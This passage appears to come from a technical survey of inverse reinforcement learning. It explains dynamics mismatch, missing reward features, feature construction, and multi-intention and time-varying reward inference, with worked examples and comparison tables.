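A demonstrator can also have correct beliefs about a world that differs from the learner's, as when a self-driving car learns from recordings of a car with different brakes. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, calculated how much this can harm maximum causal entropy IRL. Let d be the largest difference between the two transition models for any state and action, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If no reward is larger than R in absolute value, the learner loses at most

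γRd / (1 − γ)²

compared with a learner whose demonstrator faced the same dynamics as it does. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and d = 0.2, this is 18. Since no two policies can differ by more than 20, the bound guarantees very little.

Their simplest example shows where the loss comes from. One action leads to a good state, with reward 1 forever, and the other to a bad state, with reward −1 forever. In the demonstrator's world, the good action fails 10% of the time and leads to the bad state, while in the learner's world it never fails. The demonstrator always takes the good action, so it reaches the good state 90% of the time. The learner tries to match this frequency, which it can do only by choosing the bad action 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, this lowers its expected discounted return by 1.8.

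Viano and colleagues remove this loss by adding an imaginary opponent during training. The opponent takes control with a set probability and makes the worst possible move. If that probability is 10%, the opponent accounts for all the visits to the bad state, and the learner can match the demonstrator by always choosing the good action. After training, the learner acts without the opponent.

In five grid-based tasks, the standard method did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust version stayed closer to the best possible performance. The robust version did slightly worse in some cases where the demonstrator's world had little noise. The main comparison used whichever opponent strength worked best, which a user would not know in advance. If the opponent is too weak, much of the original problem remains, and if it is too strong, the learner becomes somewhat too cautious. Viano and colleagues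 suggest making a rough estimate of the demonstrator's dynamics and setting the opponent's probability to half the resulting d.

This method would not help with the walker at the cliff. She and the learner face the same path with the same real chance of slipping, so there is no mismatch between their environments for the opponent to compensate for. A learner that matches the places she visits will also take the detour.

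## Incomplete reward features

Even if the learner and the demonstrator know exactly how the environment works, the inferred reward can be wrong because the features leave out something the demonstrator cares about. Sometimes the features include the right measurements, but the reward combines them in a way that a weighted sum cannot express, as when a driver avoids speeding only near police cars. In other cases, the features omit a relevant measurement. If the dataset lacks it too, the problem is unrecorded context.

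### How an omitted feature distorts the others

Suppose cyclists can choose between a quiet 2 km route to work and a 3 km route with 1 km beside heavy traffic. Their reward is −0.25 for each kilometre and a further −0.75 for each noisy one. The short route is better by 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so Boltzmann-rational cyclists with β = 1 take it 73% of the time. A learner whose only feature is distance fits a weight of −1 per kilometre. Its predictions are exactly right for these routes and for any other pair where every extra kilometre is noisy.

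More generally, if the options always differ in noise by c times as much as they differ in distance, the fitted weight on distance is

θ(distance) + c × θ(noise).

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and more trips of the same kind do not reduce it.

The error appears when the correlation no longer holds. Suppose other cyclists choose between a quiet 5 km canal path and a 3 km road that is noisy for 2 km. The canal path is worth −1.25 to them and the road −2.25, so 73% take the canal path. The learner assigns the routes values of −5 and −3, and predicts that only 12% will take the canal path.

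If the training data contain equal numbers of both choices, the best single weight on distance is about +0.19, and the features visibly fail to fit the data. The model then predicts that 45% of cyclists take the shorter route in the first choice and 41% in the second, but the true figures are 73% and 27%. A learner that treats its feature list as complete would model the cyclists as choosing almost at random, even though the real problem is missing features.

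### Building features from simpler ones

One remedy is to construct new features from basic measurements. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (2007), did this with an algorithm called MMPBoost. It extends maximum margin planning (MMP), which looks for costs that make the demonstrated path cheaper than every alternative by a margin. MMPBoost repeats four steps:

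1. Fit the costs with the current features, and plan the cheapest path after giving a small discount to places off the demonstrated path.
2. Label places on the planned path as too cheap and places on the demonstrated path as too expensive.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish the two groups from the basic measurements.
4. Apply the classifier to the whole map and add its output as a new feature.

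In one test, a person drew paths on aerial photographs, and the basic measurements were little more than the greyscale image and five blurred copies. Ordinary MMP learned almost the same cost everywhere, so it planned straight lines. The first feature that MMPBoost built was largely a road detector, and MMPBoost planned paths much closer to the person's.

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced FIRL, which builds features from logical combinations of basic measurements, such as "driving fast and near a police car". It alternates between two steps. First, a quadratic program finds rewards that explain the demonstrations while staying close to what the current features can express. Then a regression tree groups states with similar rewards, using yes-or-no questions about the basic measurements, and each group becomes a new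 feature. According to *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), FIRL keeps a smaller part of the tree if this fits almost as well.

Levine and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated highway, where the demonstrator drove fast but not in the right-hand lane. FIRL mispredicted 22.9% of the driver's choices, MMPBoost 27.2% and ordinary MMP 27.0%. MMPBoost failed because there were many irrelevant features and its classifiers compare only two paths at a time, while FIRL considers every state. Its error fell to 24.1% when it started from a single relevant feature, but its car still sometimes sped in the right-hand lane. The comparison may favour FIRL, since FIRL's inventors chose the task.

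Both methods need someone to supply the basic measurements. Levine and colleagues point out that a FIRL reward transfers to any new environment where these measurements are well defined. However, the reward cannot include anything the measurements omit.

More recent methods generate the candidate features automatically. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses polynomials of the state variables. Matching the averages of a variable and its square, for example, also matches its variance. The method selects features by how strongly their values correlate with the probabilities of trajectories. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) likewise builds a small set of features from demonstrated states alone. These methods do not need hand-made features, but they can use only the information contained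 in the state variables.

### Gaussian-process rewards

In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. It assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards. The covariance between the rewards of two states with features x and x′ is

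v × exp(−½ Σ λⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²), summing over features j.

Here v sets how much the rewards vary overall, and λⱼ measures how relevant feature j is. If λ is 4 for noise, and two roads differ only by 1 in noise, their rewards have a correlation of exp(−2), or 0.14. If λ is 0, the correlation is 1 and noise makes no difference. The method fits the rewards and the λ values together, balancing the maximum entropy likelihood of the demonstrations against the simplicity of the reward function. The likelihood can have several peaks, so the method may need restarts.

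On the highway, with yes-or-no features, the method did only slightly better than earlier ones on the stretch of road used for training, but much better on new stretches. As with the cyclists, a reward built on the wrong features can work well until the surroundings change. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard to solve with weighted sums of features, and they expect maximum entropy IRL to do about as well when good linear features are available. Their method still needs a supplied list of features, although it can learn to ignore irrelevant ones.

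### A prior over unknown features

Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), use a method called BNP-FIRL to infer explicitly which combinations of features matter. A Gaussian process does not identify these combinations. Each combination can require, forbid or ignore each basic yes-or-no feature, so the 31 basic features in their highway test allow 3³¹, or about 600 trillion, combinations.

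The learner uses a prior called the Indian buffet process, which lets the number of combinations vary. The process adds the basic features one at a time. The m-th feature joins an existing combination with probability n/m, where n is the number of earlier features in that combination. It also starts α/m new combinations on average, so new combinations become rarer as more features are added. A random search then changes the combinations and their weights, using the Bayesian IRL likelihood to measure how well each version explains the demonstrations.

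In a grid of coloured objects, BNP-FIRL explained the behaviour with four combinations, while FIRL produced 21 and performed worse. The Gaussian process did about as well as BNP-FIRL with optimal demonstrations but worse when the demonstrator sometimes acted at random.

Choi and Kim also predicted the routes of San Francisco taxi drivers from 500 recorded trips. BNP-FIRL's routes were correct for 48.7% of the distance, against 46.9% for Bayesian IRL and 42.8% for maximum entropy IRL with the basic features. The reward it learned penalized hard left turns most. It also favored streets with limits of 20 to 30 mph over highways, which Choi and Kim attribute to the short trips, averaging 2.27 miles. BNP-FIRL assumes that the supplied features include everything relevant, but the basic features described roads and turns, not trip length. A planner that used this reward for a 40-mile journey might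 therefore wrongly avoid the highway.

### Neural rewards

Deep maximum entropy IRL, which Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues introduced in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), uses a neural network to compute the reward from the features. The gradient for the network's parameters θ is

Σ (demonstrator's visits − model's visits) × ∂r(s, a)/∂θ, summing over states and actions.

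For a weighted sum, the derivative is the feature's value, and the formula reduces to the usual difference in feature expectations. A network can also learn curves, thresholds and interactions without anyone specifying them, so it might seem to make feature design unnecessary.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Matt Barnes and colleagues, 2023) tests this idea on a model of a road network with 200 million states. The features included predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. The training data were 110 million trips made with the app's navigation switched on, so the data may reflect the app's suggestions as well as travellers' preferences.

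The reported improvement of 16 to 24% is the relative increase in the share of trips that exactly match the recommended route. For cars worldwide, this share rose to 49.6%, from 42.8% with a baseline that combined travel time and hand-tuned penalties, such as for U-turns. The 24% is for two-wheelers such as mopeds, for which worldwide data were not available. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) also reports improvements for users in live tests but gives no figures for them.

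The table compares reward models in nine metropolitan areas. All the learned rewards used the same planning algorithm, which considers many routes for the next few steps and only the best route after that. The parameter counts are for the worldwide versions.

| Reward | Parameters | Car trips matched | Two-wheeler trips matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | not applicable | 42.7% | 44.8% |
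| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate adjustment for each road segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus segment adjustments | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Nearly all of the 360 million parameters are adjustments for individual road segments. The network alone improved on the weighted sum by less than one percentage point, while the segment adjustments alone improved on it by about four. These adjustments can compensate for facts that the features miss or get wrong. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a higher reward for it.

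However, an adjustment does not identify the reason for a preference. If cyclists avoid a road because of traffic noise, its adjustment will still penalize the road after the traffic has gone, until the model learns from new trips. Barnes and colleagues note that the adjustments also cannot transfer to roads without training data.

### Why flexible rewards need the right inputs

A neural network cannot distinguish routes that differ only in a feature missing from its input. If its only input is distance, it must give a quiet 5 km route the same reward as a noisy 5 km route. Adding noise level as an input does not reveal how cyclists value it if every extra kilometre in the data is also noisy. The weights (−0.25, −0.75), (−1, 0) and (−2, +1) for distance and noise then predict the same choices, although the last set implies that cyclists enjoy noise.

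If the reward is a weighted sum of distance and noise, enough choices between routes of equal distance but different noise would determine the weights. Neural networks that fit those choices can still assign very different rewards to combinations of distance and noise that the data do not cover. This flexibility makes the reward more ambiguous unless the data cover more cases or the designer restricts the function.

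A person can supply such a restriction by teaching a missing feature directly. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the person guides a robot arm from positions where the feature is strong to positions where it is weak, such as from above a laptop to well away from it. The robot learns the feature from these movements, then learns how much weight to give it. Teaching the feature first gave a more accurate reward than deep maximum entropy IRL, which received the features the robot already knew, 27 raw coordinates, and demonstrations chosen to be especially informative. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) also found that this approach can improve generalisation and reduce the data needed. However, someone has to know which feature is missing and be able to demonstrate it.

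### Asking about neglected features

*Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu, presents a method that finds neglected features and then requests demonstrations of them. Suppose a person carries a cup past a laptop ten times, always keeping it upright but at widely varying distances from the laptop. The person may not care about the distance, or may have been too busy with the cup to control the distance. To judge how much variation is unusual, the researchers simulate trajectories that take a feature into account and others that ignore it. The robot then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the observed variation.

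The researchers tested the robot's requests with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, the score of the learned reward rose by 0.021 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned. The robot gave the named feature extra weight during learning only in the first condition, because it did not know what people were attending to in the others. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether it could find neglected features in real people's demonstrations.

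*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which pairs of trajectories a person should compare. It also adjusts the learner's prior so that poor demonstrations of a feature do not count as evidence that the feature is unimportant. Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so neither would generate questions for cyclists about noise if the list omitted it. A language model can draft the list from a description of the task, but the robot still needs a way to measure each feature.

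## Different intentions behind different trajectories

A learner that fits one reward to people who want different things will infer the wrong reward, even with complete features and an exact transition model. For example, a city's taxi records include passengers who asked for the quickest route and others who asked for the cheapest, but rarely show which request each passenger made. The learner therefore has to infer the groups and their rewards together, whereas with labels it could solve a separate IRL problem for each group. Here each trajectory has one intention throughout, although people can also change goals partway. Demonstrators who share a goal but differ in skill are a separate problem.

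### What a single reward gets wrong

Suppose three roads lead to the next town. The motorway scores 2 for speed and 0 for scenery, the coast road 0 and 2, and the middle road 1 and 1. Half the drivers care only about speed, with a weight of 2, so their reward is 4 for the motorway, 2 for the middle road and 0 for the coast road. With β = 1, they take the motorway 87% of the time, the middle road 12% and the coast road 2%. The other half care only about scenery, with the same weight, so they take the coast road 87% of the time, the middle road 12% and the motorway 2%. Over all trips, the motorway and the coast road each get 44% and the middle road 12%.

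A model that scores roads by a single weighted sum of speed and scenery has to match the average of each feature, which is 1. Only equal weights do this, and they make the three roads equally good. The model therefore predicts that 33% of drivers take the middle road, a compromise that both groups mostly avoid.

A more flexible reward with a separate value for each road would match the 44, 44 and 12% exactly, but it would not describe any individual driver. It predicts that a driver who took the motorway on Monday has a 44% chance of taking it on Tuesday. The true figure is 85%, because Monday's choice is strong evidence that the driver wants speed. Consistency within a trajectory allows a learner to separate intentions. If each trajectory contained only one choice of road, two groups with opposite tastes would produce the same data as one group with the flexible reward.

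### Clustering trajectories by their rewards

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, assume that there are K intentions. Intention k has reward weights θₖ and accounts for a share ρₖ of the trajectories. The log-likelihood of the data is

Σ log [Σ ρₖ P(τᵢ | θₖ)],

where the outer sum runs over trajectories τᵢ and the inner one over intentions. P(τᵢ | θₖ) is the product of the softmax probabilities of the recorded actions. The transition probabilities are the same for every intention, so the learner can leave them out.

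The sum inside the logarithm makes direct maximisation awkward, so they use expectation-maximization, with each trajectory's intention as the hidden quantity. The E-step computes the probability that trajectory i came from intention k, called the responsibility:

zᵢₖ = ρₖ P(τᵢ | θₖ) / Σ ρⱼ P(τᵢ | θⱼ), summing over intentions j.

For example, if a trajectory has a log-likelihood of −4 under one reward and −6 under another, and the two intentions are equally common, the responsibilities are

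e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.88 and e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.12.

If the better-fitting intention accounts for only 20% of trajectories, its responsibility drops to 0.65. Longer trajectories are easier to assign to an intention, because log-likelihoods add up over steps. With equal shares, the better-fitting intention would have a responsibility of 0.998 for a trajectory three times as long, with log-likelihoods of −12 and −18.

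The M-step maximises the expected log-likelihood under these responsibilities,

Σ zᵢₖ log ρₖ + Σ zᵢₖ log P(τᵢ | θₖ), summing over trajectories and intentions.

The two parts share no parameters, so the learner can maximise them separately. The best ρₖ is the average responsibility of intention k. The best θₖ solves an ordinary maximum likelihood IRL problem in which trajectory i has weight zᵢₖ. Almost any IRL method can solve this problem.

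In a small test, five trajectories crossed a grid while avoiding puddles and seven ignored the puddles. EM separated the two groups. It divided trajectories that fitted both intentions between clusters, which is correct because a path that happens to miss the puddles is little evidence of whether the expert was avoiding them. The test allowed for five intentions, and EM returned two distinct policies and three copies, so the extra intentions did no harm here.

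The clusters can also help a learner interpret a new demonstrator. After seeing a short trajectory, the learner uses Bayes' theorem to compute the probability of each intention, then plans with the average of the rewards, weighted by these probabilities. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, where a person imitated four styles, including one that avoided collisions but was willing to go off the road. Given a new trajectory in that style, the clustering learner did better than both a learner that ignored the earlier demonstrations and a learner that pooled all the data under a single reward.

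Planning with this average maximises expected reward, but it treats one unit of each reward as equally important. If the learner assumes the same β for everyone, it fits larger rewards to a more consistent demonstrator, who then appears to have more at stake. With responsibilities of 0.88 and 0.12, an unlikely intention whose fitted reward is eight times as large would outweigh the likely one.

### Starting points

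EM can also stop at the averaged reward it was meant to replace. With the two parents who share a car and always choose opposite roads, this happens if both rewards start with the roads equally good. Each trip then has responsibilities of 0.5 and 0.5, so the M-step fits both rewards to the same even mixture of trips and neither reward changes. Random starting weights avoid an exact tie but can still lead to a poor solution.

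*LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) starts EM from a rough grouping of the trajectories. It adds up each trajectory's features, clusters these totals with a standard method such as k-means, and fits an initial reward to each cluster. EM then refines the rewards and the assignments.

They tested this on 100 random maps with three types of terrain, where each traveller preferred one type. The table compares this starting point with random starting weights and with a learner that was given every traveller's intention. The last column shows how much reward is lost by planning with the learned rewards, after matching them to the true rewards as favourably as possible. Lower is better in every column.

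| Starting point | Rounds of EM | Negative log-likelihood | Clustering error | Lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Clustered features | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True intentions given | none | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The likelihoods barely differ, but the lost reward nearly doubles with random weights. Running EM several times and keeping the most likely solution, which is the usual advice, may therefore fail to find the best rewards.

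Snoswell and colleagues also prove that if the intentions form well-separated groups in feature space, the first round of EM will hardly change the assignments. The algorithm therefore starts near a local optimum, which may not be the true grouping.

Snoswell and colleagues then applied the method to taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments, after a preliminary analysis suggested about three groups. The clustered start reduced the average running time from 198 minutes to 68, with about the same likelihood. A simpler version, which used each cluster's average features directly as its reward weights, took 243 minutes, which they attribute to heavy overlap between the groups. Between 85% and 90% of the drivers appeared to prefer roads with higher speed limits, while smaller groups favoured other districts or types of road. These groups describe the data, but no one has been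 able to check them because the drivers' true intentions are unknown.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) used EM to cluster students by how they chose to work through problems in a tutoring program. The resulting policies predicted students' choices better than other imitation methods and two policies trained by reinforcement learning. As with the earlier evidence from real records, better prediction shows that the groups are useful, but not that the inferred rewards match what the students wanted.

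### An unknown number of intentions

Maximising the likelihood of the training data cannot determine the number of intentions, because adding another reward never lowers the best achievable likelihood. In the extreme, each trajectory could have its own reward. Choi and Kim addressed this in 2012 with DPM-BIRL, which adds a Dirichlet process mixture to Bayesian IRL. The Dirichlet process gives a prior over ways to group trajectories by intention, which allows any number of groups but favours a few large ones. DPM-BIRL samples the groupings and rewards together, and represents each reward as a weighted sum of features.

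Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined the same prior with neural rewards. They use a form of it called the Chinese restaurant process, after the image of customers who tend to join crowded tables but occasionally start a new one. The learner takes one of the M trajectories out of its group and reassigns it. Before considering what the trajectory contains, the probabilities are

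existing intention k: Mₖ / (M − 1 + α)

new intention: α / (M − 1 + α),

where Mₖ is the number of other trajectories with intention k, and α sets how readily new intentions appear.

If α = 1 and nine of ten trajectories are split into groups of six and three, these probabilities for the tenth are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The learner multiplies them by the likelihood of the trajectory under each reward. If the likelihood is 0.01 under both existing rewards and 0.2 under a new one, the products are 0.006, 0.003 and 0.02, so the trajectory has a 69% probability of coming from a new intention. The learner has no data for the new reward yet, so it uses a freshly initialised reward.

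All the intentions share one neural network that turns the basic measurements into features, and each intention has its own weights on those features. Trajectories with different goals can therefore help train the same network. After each reassignment, the algorithm updates the network and deletes any intention that has no trajectories left.

In three simulated grid environments with three intentions, the method lost less reward than DPM-BIRL and the EM method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, especially where the true rewards were not weighted sums. The researchers then varied the true number of intentions from one to six and compared the method with versions fixed at two or five. The learned policies were worse with too few intentions, because one reward had to serve conflicting goals, and with too many, because each reward was learned from fewer trajectories, although this second harm did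 not appear in the puddle test. The adaptive versions were less sensitive to the true number.

The user still influences the number of intentions through α. In a test with 48 trajectories from three intentions, α between 0.5 and 1 gave the best results, while higher values produced more intentions and lower values fewer. For 48 trajectories, the expected number of intentions under the prior alone is about 2.9 at α = 0.5 and 4.5 at α = 1, so the prior was already roughly right at the best settings.

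Preferences may also vary continuously, without distinct groups. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's Bayesian multitask method from 2011 gives every trajectory its own reward and assumes that all the rewards come from a common prior, which the learner also infers. Each person's estimate then lies between the value their own data would give and the population's average. If one driver's few trips would give a scenery weight of 3, the population's average is 1, and both sources are equally uncertain, the estimate is 2. The method suits drivers who all like scenery to different degrees, but with a single-peaked prior it suits two opposed camps less well, because the peak may lie between the camps, at a weight that no driver has.

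### Hidden codes and shared steps

The clustering methods above usually solve a planning problem for each intention in every round, which is impractical for a robot with continuous movements and unknown dynamics. Generative methods instead train one policy that can imitate several behaviours. InfoGAIL, which Yunzhu Li, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon published in 2017, gives the policy a hidden code c, such as a number from 1 to 3. One network, D, estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrators. Another, P, tries to guess the code from the step. The policy's reward is

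−log(1 − D(s, a)) + λ log P(c | s, a).

The first term rewards realistic behaviour. The second, with weight λ, rewards behaviour from which the code can be inferred, so different codes come to produce different behaviours.

The second term penalizes correct steps when intentions overlap. *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations* (Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman, 2022) gives the example of three destinations whose routes share a road up to the first exit. On that road, even a perfect guesser can give each code only a probability of 1/3. A perfectly imitated step has D = 1/2, so with λ = 1 its reward is 0.69 − 1.10 = −0.41. If the step belonged to only one route, its reward would be 0.69. In general, the penalty for a step that m intentions share is λ log m.

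The alternative, EM-GAIL, keeps the network that estimates the intention but uses it only to assign the demonstrators' steps to intentions, as in an E-step. A separate classifier output for each intention scores how realistic the policy's steps are. Once imitation is perfect, every step has a reward of 0.69, however many intentions share that step. In tests on four simulated robots and a driving task, EM-GAIL did better than InfoGAIL, particularly when the behaviours overlapped more. But as with other frequency-matching methods, the final reward is the same for every step, so it does not describe any demonstrator's goal.

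### Clustering behaviour before learning rewards

All of these methods learn groups and rewards together, so an error in one can spoil the other. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, challenge this order. They argue that a learner should first ask which trajectories look alike and only then ask why. Their method, CoMI-IRL, has three steps:

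1. Train a neural network to summarise each trajectory as a list of numbers. Training pulls together two slightly altered summaries of the same trajectory, and summaries of its segments, while pushing different trajectories apart.
2. Link each trajectory to its nearest neighbours and look for separate or densely connected groups. If there is no clean separation, choose the grouping that changes least when the settings change slightly.
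3. Run an ordinary single-intention method, such as adversarial IRL, on each group.

They compared CoMI-IRL with Ess-InfoGAIL, a 2023 successor to InfoGAIL that needs a few labelled examples and the number of behaviours. They gave it the true number. The demonstrations came from trained policies for five simulated robots, with 100 trajectories per behaviour. In the table, a clustering score of 1 means a perfect match with the true groups. Reward distance ranges from 0 (best) to 1 and ignores differences in scale and potential-based shaping. The reward distances for CoMI-IRL come from the better of its two versions.

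| Robot task | True behaviours | Clustering, CoMI-IRL | Clustering, Ess-InfoGAIL | Reward distance, CoMI-IRL | Reward distance, Ess-InfoGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Ess-InfoGAIL did even worse with the wrong number of behaviours. On Hopper, its clustering score dropped from 1.00 to 0.58 when the assumed number was six instead of three.

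Much of CoMI-IRL's advantage comes from separating the two stages rather than from its elaborate network. Grouping the raw trajectories by nearest neighbours scored 1.00 on Pusher and Hopper and 0.90 on HalfCheetah. The network mattered on Reacher and Walker, where the raw grouping scored 0.01 and 0.50 respectively.

Mone and colleagues also tried a nonparametric Bayesian method. Each round of sampling would have taken about 50 hours with planning, so they used a version without it, which scored 0 on every task except Walker, where it scored 0.07. This result is better evidence of how much computation Bayesian clustering needs in continuous tasks than of how well it works in small ones.

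Because CoMI-IRL learns each reward separately, it can add new behaviours without relearning the old rewards. In tests that introduced some of the behaviours later, it found the right final number of groups on Pusher but split the new behaviour into too many groups on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

### One goal in two styles, two goals on one path

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its fingertip to one of six targets. CoMI-IRL found twelve groups, because the arm could reach each target with its elbow bent either way. This distinction is useful for someone who wants to choose the arm's posture. Ess-InfoGAIL mostly produced one posture per target.

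However, the split made the inferred goal less accurate. The true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target, but a reward learned from elbow-up movements also penalises elbow-down ones. This is why CoMI-IRL has the worse reward distance on Reacher. Taking the higher of the two rewards for each target reduced the reward distance from 0.71 to 0.54, below Ess-InfoGAIL's 0.62. To do this, the user must know which two groups share a target, and cannot tell that from similarity of behaviour alone.

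Learning rewards first does not automatically solve the problem either. If the features include only the fingertip's distance, equally efficient movements in the two styles have the same probability, so separating them does not improve the fit. If the features also include the elbow's angle, two rewards fit better than one, since each can raise the probability of its own style from about one half to nearly one. EM will then split the styles too if the user allows enough intentions. Whether posture belongs to the goal depends on how the reward will be used. For example, a robot whose elbow bends only one way needs the reward for reaching the target rather than the one for the demonstrator's posture.

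The opposite difficulty arises when different goals share a path. Suppose trips to two destinations are identical for nine steps and differ only at the last turn. If both rewards make the shared steps equally likely, those steps cancel out of the responsibilities. A last turn with probability 0.9 under one reward and 0.1 under the other then gives responsibilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Under a similarity measure that counts all steps equally, the trips would be 90% alike and might be grouped together. CoMI-IRL's network could learn to emphasise the last turn, but its training includes no signal that a destination matters more than, say, a change of lane.

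If the recording stops before the turn, no method can identify the destination. EM then gives each intention a responsibility equal to its overall share, whereas CoMI-IRL has to put the whole trajectory in one group.

The published tests do not show which order is better when paths overlap. Mone and colleagues did not design any of their tasks around a long shared path, and the 2022 tests of overlap compared EM-GAIL with other generative methods, not with clustering by behaviour. Snoswell and colleagues' method suggests a compromise, in which the starting groups are based on similar behaviour and can then be changed according to the rewards.

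### Shared rules and individual preferences

People with different goals often obey the same rules. A driver who never enters a street may dislike it, or the street may be closed to everyone. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents MOCI, a method that aims to separate these explanations. MOCI gives each group of demonstrators its own reward weights but assumes that all groups share one set of forbidden states. If hikers who love grass never step on rock, rock might be forbidden, but a second group that seeks out rock shows that it is not.

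MOCI uses EM to estimate the groups and their weights. In each round, it also tests every unvisited state and forbids the one whose removal most increases the likelihood of the data, repeating this until the gain falls below a threshold. Forbidding a state can raise the likelihood because the probability of paths through it shifts to the remaining paths. If three routes have equal rewards and nobody takes the third, forbidding that route raises the probability of each observed trip from 1/3 to 1/2, which adds 0.41 to the trip's log-likelihood.

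MOCI compares the average gain per trip with the threshold, so this gain is the same after two trips as after twenty, even though twenty trips give much stronger evidence. If the third route were open, two drivers would both avoid it by chance 44% of the time, and twenty drivers only 0.03% of the time. So it is not surprising that MOCI inferred more false constraints when it had few demonstrations. Even with 20, it wrongly marked as forbidden some ordinary places that were not on anyone's way.

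On a grid with two groups of hikers and forbidden water, MOCI identified constraints with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two methods designed for a single type of demonstrator. But modelling the groups separately explains little of this advantage. When Shah and colleagues reran MOCI with only one set of preferences, the error averaged 0.0267 over 50 runs, compared with 0.0233 with two sets, and this difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. Pooling demonstrations from hikers who went to different places was enough to reveal most of the constraints. Separate rewards are still needed to predict which permitted route each hiker will take, and the user must specify the number of groups for MOCI to learn them.

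## Intentions that change within a trajectory

Methods that use EM to cluster whole trajectories give each trajectory a single reward, which fails when a demonstrator changes its goal midway. For example, a thirsty mouse may run into a maze to drink and then run home, passing the same junctions in opposite directions. If every trajectory follows this pattern, they all belong in one cluster, and its reward has to make the inward and outward moves at each junction equally good. Each recorded move then has a probability of 0.5, or a log-likelihood of −0.69. Using one reward for the trip in and another for the trip home, each giving the mouse's moves a probability of 0.9, would raise the log-likelihood per move to −0.11.

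The learner therefore has to find the segments and their rewards together. In 2012, Michini and How did this by assigning each step to a simple reward, such as one for reaching a particular subgoal. They used a Dirichlet process prior, which ignores the order of the steps. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues point out in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) that such methods often create redundant intentions and jump rapidly between them. In 2014, Surana and Srivastava added a preference for keeping the current intention, but the Bayesian computation can be too slow even for problems of moderate size.

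### The mouse labyrinth

Four newer methods, all tested on the same recordings, make different assumptions about how goals change. The recordings come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), in which ten thirsty mice moved freely between a home cage and a dark maze for seven hours. The maze branches like a tree, with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 nodes in all. A port at one dead end gives a drop of water and then nothing for 90 seconds. After about ten drinks, the mice could usually run straight to the port, which takes six correct turns. Another ten mice had water in their cage and none in the maze.

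### Rewards that drift

Dynamic IRL, which Ashwood, Jha and Pillow introduced in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), assumes that goals fade in and out. The reward at time t is a weighted sum of a few fixed "goal maps" uₖ, each of which gives every place a reward:

rₜ(s) = Σ αₖ(t) uₖ(s), summing over maps k.

Each weight αₖ(t) equals its previous value plus a small random change. For 127 nodes, 20 time steps and two maps, the learner estimates (127 + 20) × 2 = 294 numbers, instead of the 2,540 needed for a separate reward at every node and time step.

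The algorithm alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights, holding the other fixed each time. Because the reward differs at every time step, the algorithm has to solve a separate planning problem for each step in every round. Even so, fitting about 4,000 decisions took only 20 minutes on a laptop.

All trajectories share the same weights, so the mice have to change goals at about the same time after entering the maze. Ashwood and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar runs by the thirsty mice. The method found a "water" map and a "home" map, and home became the more rewarding place after about six seconds. The shared weights cannot show whether any individual mouse changed its goal gradually. If equal numbers of mice switched abruptly after four, five, six, seven and eight seconds, the average would still decline smoothly.

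### Switches that follow a Markov chain

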